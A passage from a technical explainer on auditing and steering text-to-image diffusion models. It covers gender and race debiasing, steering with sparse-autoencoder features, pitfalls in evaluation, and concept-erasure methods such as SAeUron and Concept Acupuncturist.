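In the second row, the 50 unadjusted images contain 42 men and the 50 adjusted images contain 10. In the third row, 29 out of 100 users who asked for a man would get a woman, which is a serious fault. The adjustment should therefore switch off when the prompt specifies a gender, and the test should include indirect wordings such as "a doctor with a beard" or "a doctor and her patient".

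This check matters with real methods too. Chakraborty and colleagues found that unmodified generators drew the requested gender in 97% to 100% of images. A method that follows one fixed gender in the early steps reduced this to between 76% and 82%. Chen and colleagues say that FairFlow is meant for prompts that don't specify the attribute.

### Which distribution is right?

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three goals in the research. Demographic parity means equal shares of each group. Proportional representation means shares that match an outside statistic, such as the makeup of the workforce. Performance parity means equally good images of every group.

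The goals of gender parity and matching real-world demographics can conflict. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew nurses as women in 58% of Gupta and Brown's images, which is close to parity but far below the 87% of American nurses who are women. Moving the model towards 50% would satisfy an auditor who wants parity but worsen the result for one who wants the images to match the workforce. Auditors can use activations to study how the model arrives at 58%, but not to decide which target is right.

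Parity depends on the list of groups. Shi and colleagues used four racial categories, so parity means 25% for each, while *EquiSteer* (2026) uses five and aims for 20%. *FairGen* (2025) explicitly leaves the definition of a fair distribution to others. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user chooses equal shares, regional or global statistics, or a custom mix. This makes the choice visible, though a company still has to set a default for users who don't choose.

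Smith and colleagues also point out that most studies measure the distance to a target without stating what distance is acceptable. If the auditor in the worked example had set a tolerance of 40% to 60% men, the measured 52% would not quite prove compliance, because its interval runs from 42% to 62%. The same share in about 150 images would be enough to prove it.

### Labelling people who do not exist

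The people in generated images have no actual identity to check a label against. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators must rely on visual cues such as skin tone and hairstyle. A classifier with only the labels "man" and "woman" will also assign androgynous faces to one of the two.

DeepFace was trained mainly on real photographs. Gupta and Brown compared its labels with one person's judgment on 50 generated images and found agreement on 48. That level of agreement is good enough to detect a 97% share of men, but it only weakly supports a result near 50%. For P2, Shi and colleagues used one face classifier both to label the data for finding the features and to score the corrected images, so its mistakes could affect both steps.

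*EquiSteer* includes a partial check with human labels. People labelled 50 images per condition, and on two models the share they perceived as white fell from 66–68% to about 15%, slightly below the 20% target. The large drop is therefore not an artefact of an automatic classifier.

### Historical and factual prompts

An image can get people's gender or race wrong even when the prompt names neither. In 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) measured this problem with prompts about historical events, such as one asking for the Founding Fathers of the United States. On average, two methods for increasing diversity reduced factual accuracy by 11% and nearly tripled the divergence from the real level of diversity.

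An internal correction can cause the same error, because a steering vector for gender affects "a senator in 1850" as well as "a senator". The operator needs a separate check that detects factual prompts and turns the correction off. Turning it off does not guarantee an accurate picture, because historical accuracy may also require more diversity than the model produces by default.

### When one attribute moves with another

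*Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) corrected one attribute at a time in SDXL by pushing the noise prediction away from a described concept. Two people labelled 200 images per occupation before and after the change, without knowing which were which.

| Occupation and correction | Intended change | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, fewer women | women 99.5% → 13% | young 72% → 10%; black 17% → 42% |
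| Firefighter, fewer white people | white 89% → 11% | young 69% → 27% |
| CEO, fewer elderly people | elderly 56% → 0.5% | white 94% → 53% |

All three corrections overshot, and each changed at least one attribute it was not meant to change. The description of what to avoid for nurses included "young female", which may partly explain the change in age. The CEOs became more ethnically diverse, but 96.5% were still men. An auditor should therefore measure every attribute after each correction, including those the correction does not target.

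Debiasing can also change the background of an image. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* that when earlier methods changed the race of a "successful man with his house", they often changed the house as well. This could replace one stereotype with another about wealth.

A correction can also reverse a stereotype, and a single summary score may hide this. Chakraborty and colleagues gave Fair Diffusion a list of the differences they found between pictures of men and women at work. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, their overall bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.02. But when they added up the differences regardless of direction, the total was 129% of the original. Reversed differences had cancelled out others in the overall score.

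Their own method uses the average of the predictions for "man" and "woman" in the early steps, then switches to the gender the user requested. By the measure that ignores direction, it removed 58% to 72% of the differences tied to the occupation and kept the requested gender in at least 95% of images. The age gap between men and women shrank by only 29% to 40%, which the researchers attribute to details that form in later steps.

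## Steering an image and checking that the steering worked

FairFlow and similar methods shift activations in a chosen direction to change who appears across many pictures. The same operation can change one thing in one picture, such as the colour of a dress. The result is harder to judge, because a shift large enough to turn the dress red may also change the wearer's face or the street behind her.

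### The procedure

1. Generate the picture normally, and keep the prompt, the starting noise and the settings.
2. Select a direction that corresponds to the wanted change, such as an SAE feature for red fabric.
3. Choose a layer and a range of denoising steps.
4. Choose a region. A segmentation model can outline the dress.
5. Choose several strengths to try.
6. Regenerate the picture at each strength, from the same prompt and noise, adding the direction at the chosen layer, steps and region.
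7. Compare each result with the original, separately inside and outside the region.

Choosing which steps to steer often takes trial and error. On FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues steered only the first five of seven steps because steering all seven produced visible artefacts.

Xu and colleagues write the sixth step as

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

Here $h_{t,p}$ is the original activation at step $t$ for image region $p$, and $\hat u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. The mask $M_p$ is 1 for regions inside the dress and 0 elsewhere. $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and step, which the researchers measured on 200 ordinary generations. The strength $\rho$ sets the size of the push as a fraction of that typical length.

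If the typical length is 200 and $\rho$ is 0.3, the push has length 60. When the direction is at right angles to an activation of typical length, the push turns the activation by about 17 degrees and makes it 4% longer. Without $R(t)$, the same setting could produce a stronger push at some steps than at others, relative to the activation. In FLUX.1, activations grow about tenfold during generation, so a push of constant size would be about a tenth as strong at the end as at the start, relative to the activation.

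Even if the engineer uses a mask to add the direction to only part of the image, the background can still change, because image regions exchange information in every later attention layer.

### Four sources of directions

The most direct source is a set of contrasting examples. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used 100 pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and averaged the differences between their activations:

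$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-})$$

Averaging across pairs cancels much of what is specific to any one pair. In two of the three autoregressive models studied, which produce both text and images, directions from pairs of sentences steered images better than directions from pairs of images. Image pairs are also much harder to prepare. These results may not carry over to diffusion models, and simple subtraction does not always work, as the FairFlow experiments showed.

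A single direction may also be too simple for a property that comes in degrees. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in three configurations of FLUX.1, such properties generally follow a curve through activation space. Steering in a straight line then works for small changes but departs from the curve for large ones.

Steering directions can also come from SAE features. These don't require contrasting examples for each new concept, but someone has to find the right feature among thousands.

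Engineers can also steer the encoded prompt and leave the denoising network alone. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained an SAE on a late layer of the text encoder. To steer, the user types a concept such as "winter", and the method adds that concept's features to the encoded prompt:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(\lambda\,\text{Enc}(x_C))$$

Here $x$ is the encoded prompt, $x_C$ is the encoded concept, and Enc and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the SAE's encoder and decoder. A positive $\lambda$ adds the concept and a negative one removes it. One SAE works for many concepts and for every generator that uses the same text encoder. Steering added only 0.14 seconds to the three seconds that Stable Diffusion 1.4 took per picture.

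On I2P, a collection of risky prompts, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 17.8% to 2.6% at $\lambda = -0.1$ and to 0.4% at $\lambda = -0.5$. But strong settings had side effects. When the researchers added "winter" to a picture of a tree and a bench, the style of the bench changed too.

The encoded prompt has no image regions, so a mask cannot confine this kind of edit. *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) confines it to one word instead. The method compares the SAE features of prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing", keeps the features that increase most from the first to the second, and adds them only to the word "woman". In a picture of a woman and a child, only the woman laughs. The edit's strength increases over the denoising steps so that the layout can form before the edit takes full effect.

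The last source is a small trained adapter. For Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, the direction is a change in the model's weights, which they store as a LoRA. An age slider, for example, learns to shift the noise prediction for "person" towards "old person" and away from "young person":

$$\epsilon_{\text{slider}}(c) = \epsilon(c) + \eta\sum_{p}\big[\epsilon(c_{+},p) - \epsilon(c_{-},p)\big]$$

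The target $c$ is "person", $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the two extremes, and $\eta$ sets the size of the shift during training. Each $p$ is an attribute that should stay the same, such as a race. It appears in both extremes, so it largely cancels out. After training, the user controls the slider by changing $\alpha$, a number that multiplies the LoRA's weight changes. The researchers left the LoRA off during the early denoising steps to preserve the image's layout.

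Adding the terms for $p$ reduced the share of pictures in which the age slider changed the person's apparent race or gender from 36% to 10%. Sliders can also learn from pairs of pictures when words are too vague, for instance to control eye size. The main drawback is that each concept needs a new training run, though *FreeSliders* (2025) presents a version that needs no training.

### A thousand tests of single features

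In September 2026, Xu and colleagues published the most systematic test of SAE features as steering directions. They trained 150 SAEs, each with 18,432 features, on five layers of two diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They found the features to steer with using D-Scope, their method for matching a written request to image patches.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning a useful dictionary. One SAE on an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt had an explained variance of 0.9997, where 1 is perfect, but used only 1.5% of its features, fewer than 300. The others had stopped responding, so an auditor could not find them with any request. An auditor who buys or downloads an SAE should check what share of its features is in use.

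To steer images, the researchers used the 15 SAEs from a middle layer of each model. They wrote 1,000 test cases by pairing each of 100 changes with ten prompts. The changes covered colour, material, pattern, appearance and shape, such as turning a wooden chair into a metal one or opening a closed umbrella. Half of the prompts did not specify the attribute being changed, and the other half contradicted the change, such as by asking for a green dress when the change was to make it red.

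A direct search for "red dress" can return a feature for dresses, which doesn't affect the colour. A contrastive search first subtracts the embedding of "dress", so that mostly "red" remains.

For each case, they used SigLIP 2, a network that scores how well a picture fits a text, to measure how much better the area around the object matched the request. They used LPIPS to measure how much the rest of the picture changed. They also built two references, a target picture generated from a rewritten prompt and a direction computed from that picture's activations.

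The table gives the gain on the object, then the change outside it, both multiplied by 1,000. SANA-Sprint derives from SANA, a slower model that the researchers steered with SANA-Sprint's features. The first row uses the SAE with the highest gain for each model.

| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature | 33.4 / 166 | 22.6 / 55 | 30.0 / 242 |
| Direction from the target picture | 38.8 / 147 | 29.0 / 60 | 34.8 / 219 |
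| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 / 393 | 36.4 / 290 | 39.3 / 421 |

A single feature achieved 86%, 78% and 86% of the gain from the target-picture direction. The averages over all 15 SAEs were 79%, 69% and 82%. Colours and patterns were fairly easy to change, but opening an umbrella or making a rose bloom with one feature was harder.

Users can obtain the target-picture direction in practice, although the researchers treat it as an ideal reference. Anyone who can ask for a red dress can usually write a prompt that includes one, and generating that picture takes one extra run. On SANA-Sprint and SANA, the resulting direction gave a larger gain than the SAE feature and disturbed the rest of the picture less. The practical advantage of the SAE feature is that a person can look at the patches behind it before using it.

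The contrastive search gave a larger gain than the direct search with every SAE on all three models, but it did not reliably reduce the change outside the object. That change fell with 14 of the 15 SAEs on Nitro-1-PixArt and eight of the 15 on SANA-Sprint, and it rose with all 15 on SANA.

### Picking the best strength for each case

The gains in the table are higher than a user should expect, because Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths between 0.05 and 1.5 for each case and reported the one with the highest gain.

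Even if a direction has no real effect on the target, its measured gain will vary a little from one strength to the next, because any push alters the picture slightly. If the ten gains vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the largest will average about $1.54\,\sigma$, so the direction would appear to work. In practice, gains at neighbouring strengths are similar, which reduces this inflation but does not eliminate it.

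The researchers chose strengths for the target-picture direction in the same way, but the comparison is still biased. If this choice added 10 points to both gains on SANA-Sprint, the true gains would be 23.4 and 28.8, and the feature would achieve 81% of the reference gain, not 86%. The rewritten prompt had only one attempt per case, so the table understates its advantage in gain over steering.

SigLIP 2 was also used to help find the feature, choose the steering strength and score the result. If it misidentifies a reddish glow as a red dress, all three steps will be biased towards the glow.

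This selection can also make the damage look worse than necessary. In one example with a red dress, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 did not increase the gain but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. A small random difference in the gain could lead the rule to pick the higher strength. A fairer test would choose one strength using some of the cases and measure both scores on the others, or show the scores at every strength.

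### Why a feature can detect a concept but not produce it

An SAE's encoder determines what activates a feature, while its decoder supplies the direction that an engineer adds to steer the image. Examples that activate the feature therefore show what the encoder responds to, but not how adding the decoder's direction will affect later layers.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature in a language model two scores. The input score measures how well the feature's activations match its apparent concept, and the output score measures how well its effect on the generated text matches that concept. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant.

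Image generators may have a similar split. Szokalski and Modrzejewski added their human-figure feature at 500 times its largest recorded activation, the setting that looked best in their trials, and got grey-blue pictures. This may have pushed the activations far outside the range that later layers can process. Another possible explanation is that the feature responds to a figure that other parts of the network have already produced.

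Some features may work only in combination with others or with a suitable prompt. Shabalin and colleagues found that subtracting features from FLUX.1's activations removed only small details and required much more complex prompts than adding features.

Xu and colleagues found that a single feature in SANA-Sprint can detect nudity well. They chose the feature using 77 pictures that people had labelled for nudity. On 118 new pictures, its strength separated nude from non-nude ones with an AUROC of 0.980. They did not test whether it could also control nudity. An engineer who wants control should shortlist features by what activates them, then add each one to a few generations and choose among them by how the images change.

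### A checklist for steering claims

An auditor who reads that a method "controls" some attribute can ask for five checks.

1. **A random direction as a control.** Any strong push changes a picture, and some of those changes will raise the target score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a test suite for language models, builds its control by shuffling which examples count as positive and then computing a direction in the usual way. The 1,000 steering cases by Xu and colleagues compare features with no intervention and with the two references, but not with a random direction.

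2. **Equal overall change to the image.** A method can look stronger simply because it alters more. Yamamoto and colleagues, who steer with a language model that reads activations, led Concept Sliders by 24 percentage points under their strictest cap on image change but by only 5 under the loosest. A comparison without a stated cap could have given either impression.

3. **New prompts, including some that should not change.** Kim and Ghadiyaram trained their nudity SAE on the I2P prompts and then tested it on them, so the 0.4% may be too optimistic. Their better evidence comes from four collections of disguised prompts that the SAE had not seen, where steering reduced nudity from about 88% of pictures to 4%. Prompts outside the target matter as much. *MidSteer* (2026) describes turning horses into motorcycles in SDXL. Two existing methods managed this but failed when the prompt already asked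 for a motorcycle, and one of them also failed on cows. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), a plain contrastive direction for blurring one kind of subject blurred unrelated pictures just as much.

4. **Separate scores for the target and for the rest.** One similarity score for the whole picture can hide a ruined background. The second score should also cover attributes that matter to people, as Gandikota and colleagues did by counting changes of race and gender.

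5. **Human raters as well as model judges.** Automatic scores sometimes point the wrong way. Gandikota and colleagues made a slider to repair distorted objects, and in 80% of 250 pairs most raters found the repaired picture more realistic. FID, however, improved when they moved the slider the other way and made the distortions worse. For a slider that fixes hands, raters saw distorted hands in 62% of ordinary SDXL pictures and 22% of adjusted ones.

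A model judge is acceptable for large numbers of images if someone has checked its ratings against people's. Zeng and colleagues showed their judge the steered and unsteered outputs unlabeled and in random order. Its agreement with human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two equally common answers, that would mean agreement in 81% of cases, which is good enough to rank methods that differ clearly but not ones that are close.

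What raters are asked also matters. Kim and Ghadiyaram asked 22 people which of two pictures had better visual quality. The raters preferred the steered picture 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. This supports the claim that steering did not reduce visual quality, but the raters did not judge whether it had changed anything else in the pictures.

### How a missing check misleads

Xu and colleagues also used single features to suppress ten artistic styles, such as mosaic and watercolour. This time they included a control, repeating each test with the feature for a different style. The table compares two of their SAEs on SANA-Sprint. A style counts as suppressed if a classifier no longer recognises it.

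| Measure | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Target style suppressed | 89.0% | 53.8% |
| Suppressed using another style's feature | 49.5% | 3.5% |
| Other styles still recognisable | 52.6% | 96.4% |
| Objects still recognisable | 57.8% | 92.5% |

The first SAE has the best score in the first row, but much of its 89% comes from general damage to the picture, because steering with the wrong feature also removed the style about half the time. The last two rows also show this damage, since the classifiers no longer recognized nearly half of the other styles and more than 40% of the objects.

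With the second SAE, the wrong feature had no measurable effect on average, since the classifier missed 3.5% of the styles even without intervention. The second SAE's average effect of 53.8% is smaller but more specific. It also varied widely by style, with the mosaic style suppressed in every picture and the neon-line style in only 2.5%.

### Would a new prompt do as well?

In the thousand cases, rewriting the prompt gave a larger gain than steering the best single feature on all three models, and it needs no access to activations. But it also changed the area outside the object between 1.7 and about five times as much. Rewriting the prompt is therefore the better choice when any picture of a red dress will do, while steering makes sense when a user wants to make the dress in a particular picture red and keep the rest mostly the same.

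Part of that difference may come from the mask, because Xu and colleagues confined the steering to the object but let the rewritten prompt affect the whole picture. They did not test steering against using the rewritten prompt to regenerate only the masked area, which would be a tougher comparison.

Changing the prompt partway through a generation is another alternative that takes little compute. Gandikota and colleagues tested this by starting with the ordinary prompt and adding a second one, such as "old person", after the layout had formed. For age, this raised the CLIP score by 3.1 points with an LPIPS change of 0.13, while the slider raised it by 3.9 points with a change of 0.06. For an edit to the sky, the two methods performed almost equally well.

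Negative prompts, which tell the generator what to avoid, also work almost as well as steering in easy cases. On the I2P prompts, a negative prompt reduced nudity to 0.7%, compared with 0.4% for Concept Steerers. But on the disguised prompts, 27% of pictures still showed nudity with the negative prompt, compared with 4% with steering.

Prompts give only coarse control over how strong an attribute is. Kamenetsky and colleagues note that a user can write "a slight smile" or "a wide grin" but cannot move smoothly between them. Changing the prompt also can't replace steering for an auditor who wants to know what one feature does, because a new prompt changes activations throughout the network.

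## Removing a concept by switching off its features

Xu and colleagues suppressed an artistic style in one picture at a time. Concept erasure suppresses a concept on every request, as a company would need if it never wanted its generator to draw a certain cartoon character. Engineers can either change the model's weights or, without changing them, block the concept's features whenever the model runs.

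### Who can use which route

Changing a model's weights to remove a concept requires the model file and usually further training. The edited model runs at its normal speed, and any copy of the file includes the edit. But many of these methods need a new training run for each concept, and it is hard to tell what else the training changed.

To block features, the operator has to read and change activations while the model runs. The model file stays the same, so a company could block nudity on a children's website and allow it for a museum. The company can also undo the block at any time, because detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026, *SAEmnesia*).

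Blocking features protects a model only if the operator hosts it. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Acupuncturist* that people who download the files can leave out the blocking code, whereas they would have to change the weights again to undo an edit to them. Even editing the weights achieves little if the original model is already public, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 is.

### How SAeUron blocks a concept

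*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) introduced the blocking method that most later work starts from. The paper used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 kinds of object.

1. Skip each cross-attention block in turn, and see which omission does most damage. One upsampling block mattered most for objects and the next one for styles.
2. Collect activations from these two blocks. The researchers used 80 prompts for each object, once plain and once in each style, which makes 81,600 prompts. With 50 denoising steps and 256 image regions, this gives about a billion activations per block.
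3. Train an SAE with 20,480 features on each block. This took 28 hours for objects and 59 for styles on one graphics card.
4. Score every feature for the unwanted concept, and select those above a threshold.
5. During generation, pass the block's activations through the SAE. Wherever a selected feature is more active than its average, multiply it by a negative number.
6. Turn the features back into an activation, add the part that the SAE could not reconstruct, and pass the result to the next block.

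The score picks features that are active for the concept and quiet otherwise:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{c}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{c}} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{other}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{other}}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{c}$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on pictures with the concept, and $\mu_i^{\text{other}}$ is its average on other pictures, both at the same denoising step. Suppose the concept is bears, and the averages of all features add up to 30 on bear pictures and 25 on the rest. A feature that averages 0.60 on bears and 0.05 elsewhere scores $0.020 - 0.002 = 0.018$. A fur feature might average 0.90 on bears but 0.60 elsewhere, because cats and rabbits also have fur. It scores only $0.030 - 0.024 = 0.006$, so the method would choose the first feature and not the fur feature.

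For styles, the researchers set the threshold at the 99.999th percentile, which selects a single feature at each step. For objects, they tuned the threshold separately and used 1.9 features on average.

The fifth step reverses a selected feature rather than just switching it off. It replaces the feature's strength $s_i$ with $\gamma\,\mu_i^{c} s_i$, where $\gamma$ is the negative multiplier. With $\gamma = -5$, an average $\mu_i^{c}$ of 0.60 and a current strength $s_i$ of 0.80, the new strength is −2.4, so the feature now pushes the activation away from bears three times as hard as it had pushed towards them. A multiplier of −1 was enough for every style, but objects needed multipliers ranging from −1 for waterfalls to −30 for cats.

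Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron slows generation by about 10%. The slowdown depends heavily on the system. Cassano and colleagues measured 2.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Xiahou and colleagues measured 73% on SDXL-Turbo.

### Good with styles, weaker with objects

The 50 styles and 20 objects come from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that uses image classifiers to check what a model can still draw. The table compares SAeUron with SalUn, which retrains the weights most relevant to the concept. "Same kind" means other styles for a target style and other objects for a target object.

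| Method and target | Target removed | Same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, styles | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| SalUn, styles | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| SAeUron, objects | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SalUn, objects | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

SAeUron had the best average score of ten methods for removing styles. For removing objects it came second to SalUn, mainly because blocking an object often spoiled the style of the picture. It used 2.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 30.8 for SalUn.

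These are favourable conditions, since the SAE had trained on the very styles and objects that the benchmark asks it to remove. The researchers also trained an SAE on only 25 of the styles. It removed those styles 99.8% of the time, but styles it had never seen only 51.0% of the time. Blocking an unseen style also did more damage to the other styles, which the classifier then recognised only 67.4% of the time. Cywiński and Deja count the 51% as successful generalisation, but if a company had to block a new character that the SAE hadn't trained on, about half of the pictures would still show it.

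### One feature per concept

An ordinary SAE may spread one concept over several features, leaving an engineer to find the right combination. Cassano and colleagues start from a trained SAE, assign each of the 70 concepts its highest-scoring feature, and continue training with labels taken from the prompts. For each concept in a picture, training adds the penalty $-\log\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is the raw score of the assigned feature. The penalty is 0.69 at $v = 0$ and 0.05 at $v = 3$, so the feature learns to respond strongly to its concept. Another penalty discourages object features and style features from rising and falling together.

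The next table compares this method, SAEmnesia, with SAeUron, which the researchers reran from its published files. The first row averages the three benchmark scores for objects.

| Measure | SAeUron | SAEmnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on objects | 82.3% | 91.5% |
| Settings to try per concept | 210 | 7 |
| Average multiplier | −21 | −7 |
| Targets removed when blocking nine objects | 64.0% | 92.4% |
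| Other concepts kept when blocking nine objects | 48.4% | 60.9% |
| Unseen styles removed | 50.7% | 53.1% |

Supervision made objects much easier to remove, but it hardly helped with unseen styles. Blocking nine objects at once still removed about four in ten of the concepts the model should have kept. Supervision also didn't separate similar animals, since at ten denoising steps cats and dogs had the same most active feature, as in SAeUron.

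Nudity was also spread across more than one feature. On a set of risky prompts, an automatic detector found 743 exposed body parts in the unmodified model's pictures. Blocking one feature reduced the count to 47, and blocking two reduced it to 9. SAeUron used 205 features and left 18. The researchers needed two features because their only nudity prompts were "naked man" and "naked woman".

Large negative multipliers can also ruin the picture. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports that these multipliers push activations outside the network's normal range, which causes visible artefacts. The benchmark can miss this damage because it counts a target as removed whenever the classifier fails to recognise it, even if the picture is badly distorted.

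The researchers' remedy uses the SAE only as a detector. It finds the image regions where the concept's features are active and replaces each region's activation with that of a randomly chosen region elsewhere in the same image. For example, a horse in a field is replaced with more field. This method needs no multiplier, and it raised the average score on objects to 95.3%, slightly above SalUn's 94.3%. It is less suited to styles, which usually leave no unaffected region to copy from.

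### Training the correction into the weights

In October 2026, Xiahou and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used an SAE to work out how the activations should change, then trained the model to make that change without the SAE.

1. Score the features of four published SAEs for SDXL-Turbo in much the same way as SAeUron does. Choose the block that contains the highest-scoring feature, and select every feature in it that scores at least a fifth as much.
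2. Run prompts that contain the concept, and record what goes into the block. Multiply the selected features by negative factors, with the largest for the top feature, to calculate a corrected output.
3. Train only this block to turn the recorded inputs into the corrected outputs. For prompts without the concept, train it to reproduce its original outputs.
4. Put the block back into the model and discard the SAE.

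Training from recorded inputs avoids running the rest of the network. It took 11 minutes, compared with 21 when each prompt went through the model again.

The table shows the share of one-step SDXL-Turbo pictures in which a classifier did not find the target.

| Target | Unedited model | SAeUron | Concept Acupuncturist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 7% | 14% | 94% |
| Van Gogh style | 58% | 77% | 96% |
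| Church | 2% | 50% | 84% |
| Parachute | 2% | 34% | 46% |

The classifier missed the Van Gogh style in more than half of the unedited pictures (first column), so the 96% for that style is less impressive than the 94% for nudity. Parachutes still appeared in most pictures after the edit, perhaps because their representation is spread over many features.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model family it was designed for, SAeUron removed slightly more (97% versus 95%), but it also changed pictures of unrelated subjects far more (an FID of 267 versus 82). Cywiński and Deja reported an FID of 61 on their own benchmark, so the settings in this comparison may have been too strong.

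Concept Acupuncturist also has side effects. When the target was nudity, it sometimes removed the whole person. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this to suppressing features without specifying what the model should draw instead, and they recommend a weaker correction in such cases.

### Measuring precision inside the model

Xiahou and colleagues also propose two measures of how precisely an edit changes the model's features. The Feature Overlap score takes the 20 most active SAE features before and after the edit. If $r_c$ is the share that stays the same for prompts with the concept, and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the share for other prompts, then

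$$\text{FO} = \frac{(1 - r_c) + r_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

If 3 of the 20 features stay the same for church prompts and 19 of 20 for other prompts, the score is $(0.85 + 0.95)/2 = 0.90$. The Feature Activation Correlation score uses the same formula but replaces the shares with the cosine similarity between average activations before and after removal, so it also reflects changes in activation strength.

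Concept Acupuncturist averaged 0.90 and 0.96 on the two measures. The next best method, ESD, which fine-tunes the weights, averaged 0.76 and 0.73. The researchers warn that measures based on SAE features may favour methods that use SAEs. The concern is greater here because Concept Acupuncturist's training directly targets the features that the scores examine. A high score confirms that the training worked on that block, but gives little evidence about whether the concept survives in other blocks.

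The single number also doesn't distinguish an unedited model, which scores $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$, from a model whose features have all changed, which scores $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. An auditor should ask for the two halves separately and still check the pictures. ESD beat Concept Acupuncturist on both measures for parachutes, yet its four-step pictures for those prompts looked abstract and cartoonish.

### The entanglement limit

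Removing the concept of a horse may also damage the generator's images of donkeys, because the network represents the two animals in similar ways. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues proved in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (September 2026) that, under certain assumptions, no removal method can avoid such side effects.

They look at one layer and one denoising step, and average the activations over the whole image, so each prompt gives one point. All the points from prompts that produce a horse make up the horse region. The theorem relates four quantities:

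- $\kappa$, the overlap, is the share of the horse region that the regions of other concepts also cover, after slightly enlarging them all.
- $\varepsilon$, the leak, is the highest probability that any prompt still produces a horse after the edit.
- $\gamma$, the side effect, is how far the edit moves the activations for other concepts, on average.
- $L$, the sensitivity, is the most that the probability of a horse can change when the activation moves by one unit.

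The result is

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}$$

Removing a concept has to move the activations for other concepts further when the removal is more thorough or the overlap between them is greater. If there is any overlap, removing the concept completely always has side effects. With the measured sensitivity of 0.174 and a permitted leak of 5%, removing horses (overlap $\kappa = 0.81$) must move the activations for other concepts by at least 4.4 units on average. For castles ($\kappa = 0.27$), the minimum is 1.5 units.

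To lower the probability of a horse from 1 to $\varepsilon$, an edit has to move the activation by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Activations in the same region that come from prompts for other concepts have to move just as far.

This argument assumes that the probability of a horse changes smoothly with the activation. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing prompts within the unedited model, whereas the proof compares the edited model with the unedited one. They also assume that successful removal moves every point in the horse region by some minimum distance. They measured clear average shifts for six methods, but these averages don't establish a shift for every prompt.

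The most demanding assumption treats the overlap as the share of prompts for other concepts that fall inside the removed concept's region. Even if ponies and donkeys cover 81% of the horse region, it doesn't follow that 81% of prompts about everything else, including castles and cars, fall inside it. The theorem also bounds how far activations move, and a pony's activation can move without spoiling the image of the pony.

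### Damage to related concepts

Wang and colleagues then tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by removing dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles in turn. Indirect prompts describe a typical setting without naming the target, such as "a jockey at the racetrack". The unedited model generated the target for 59% of these prompts. The last column shows how pictures of related concepts compare with the unedited model's, which count as 100%.

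| Method | Route | Removed when named | Still drawn for indirect prompts | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | weights | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | weights | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| STEREO | weights | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| SEOT | run time | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| SLD | run time | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| SAeUron | run time | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0% |

No method removed more than 90% of targets while keeping more than 80% of related concepts. Changing the weights and intervening at run time could each give thorough or cautious removal, so the choice between them does not determine how much damage an engineer must accept.

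On average, more indirect prompts still produced the target concept with SAeUron than with any other method in Wang and colleagues' table. Yet SAeUron preserved no more related concepts than SLD, which removed targets far more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues explain that SAeUron changes only a few features, which spares related concepts but leaves the target easier to produce. Their averages support the point about the target but not the one about related concepts. SAeUron's results varied greatly between targets, and its SAE came from a different version of Stable Diffusion, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

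The damage done by STEREO, the most aggressive method, followed the overlap exactly. It kept 32% of related concepts when removing castles, the target with the least overlap, and 2% when removing dogs, the target with the most. But the concepts related to dogs were all dogs themselves (puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers), so a model that can no longer draw dogs should fail to draw them. The castle list contained palaces and cathedrals, which an engineer would want to keep. Some of the apparent link between overlap and damage may therefore come from how closely each list matches its target.

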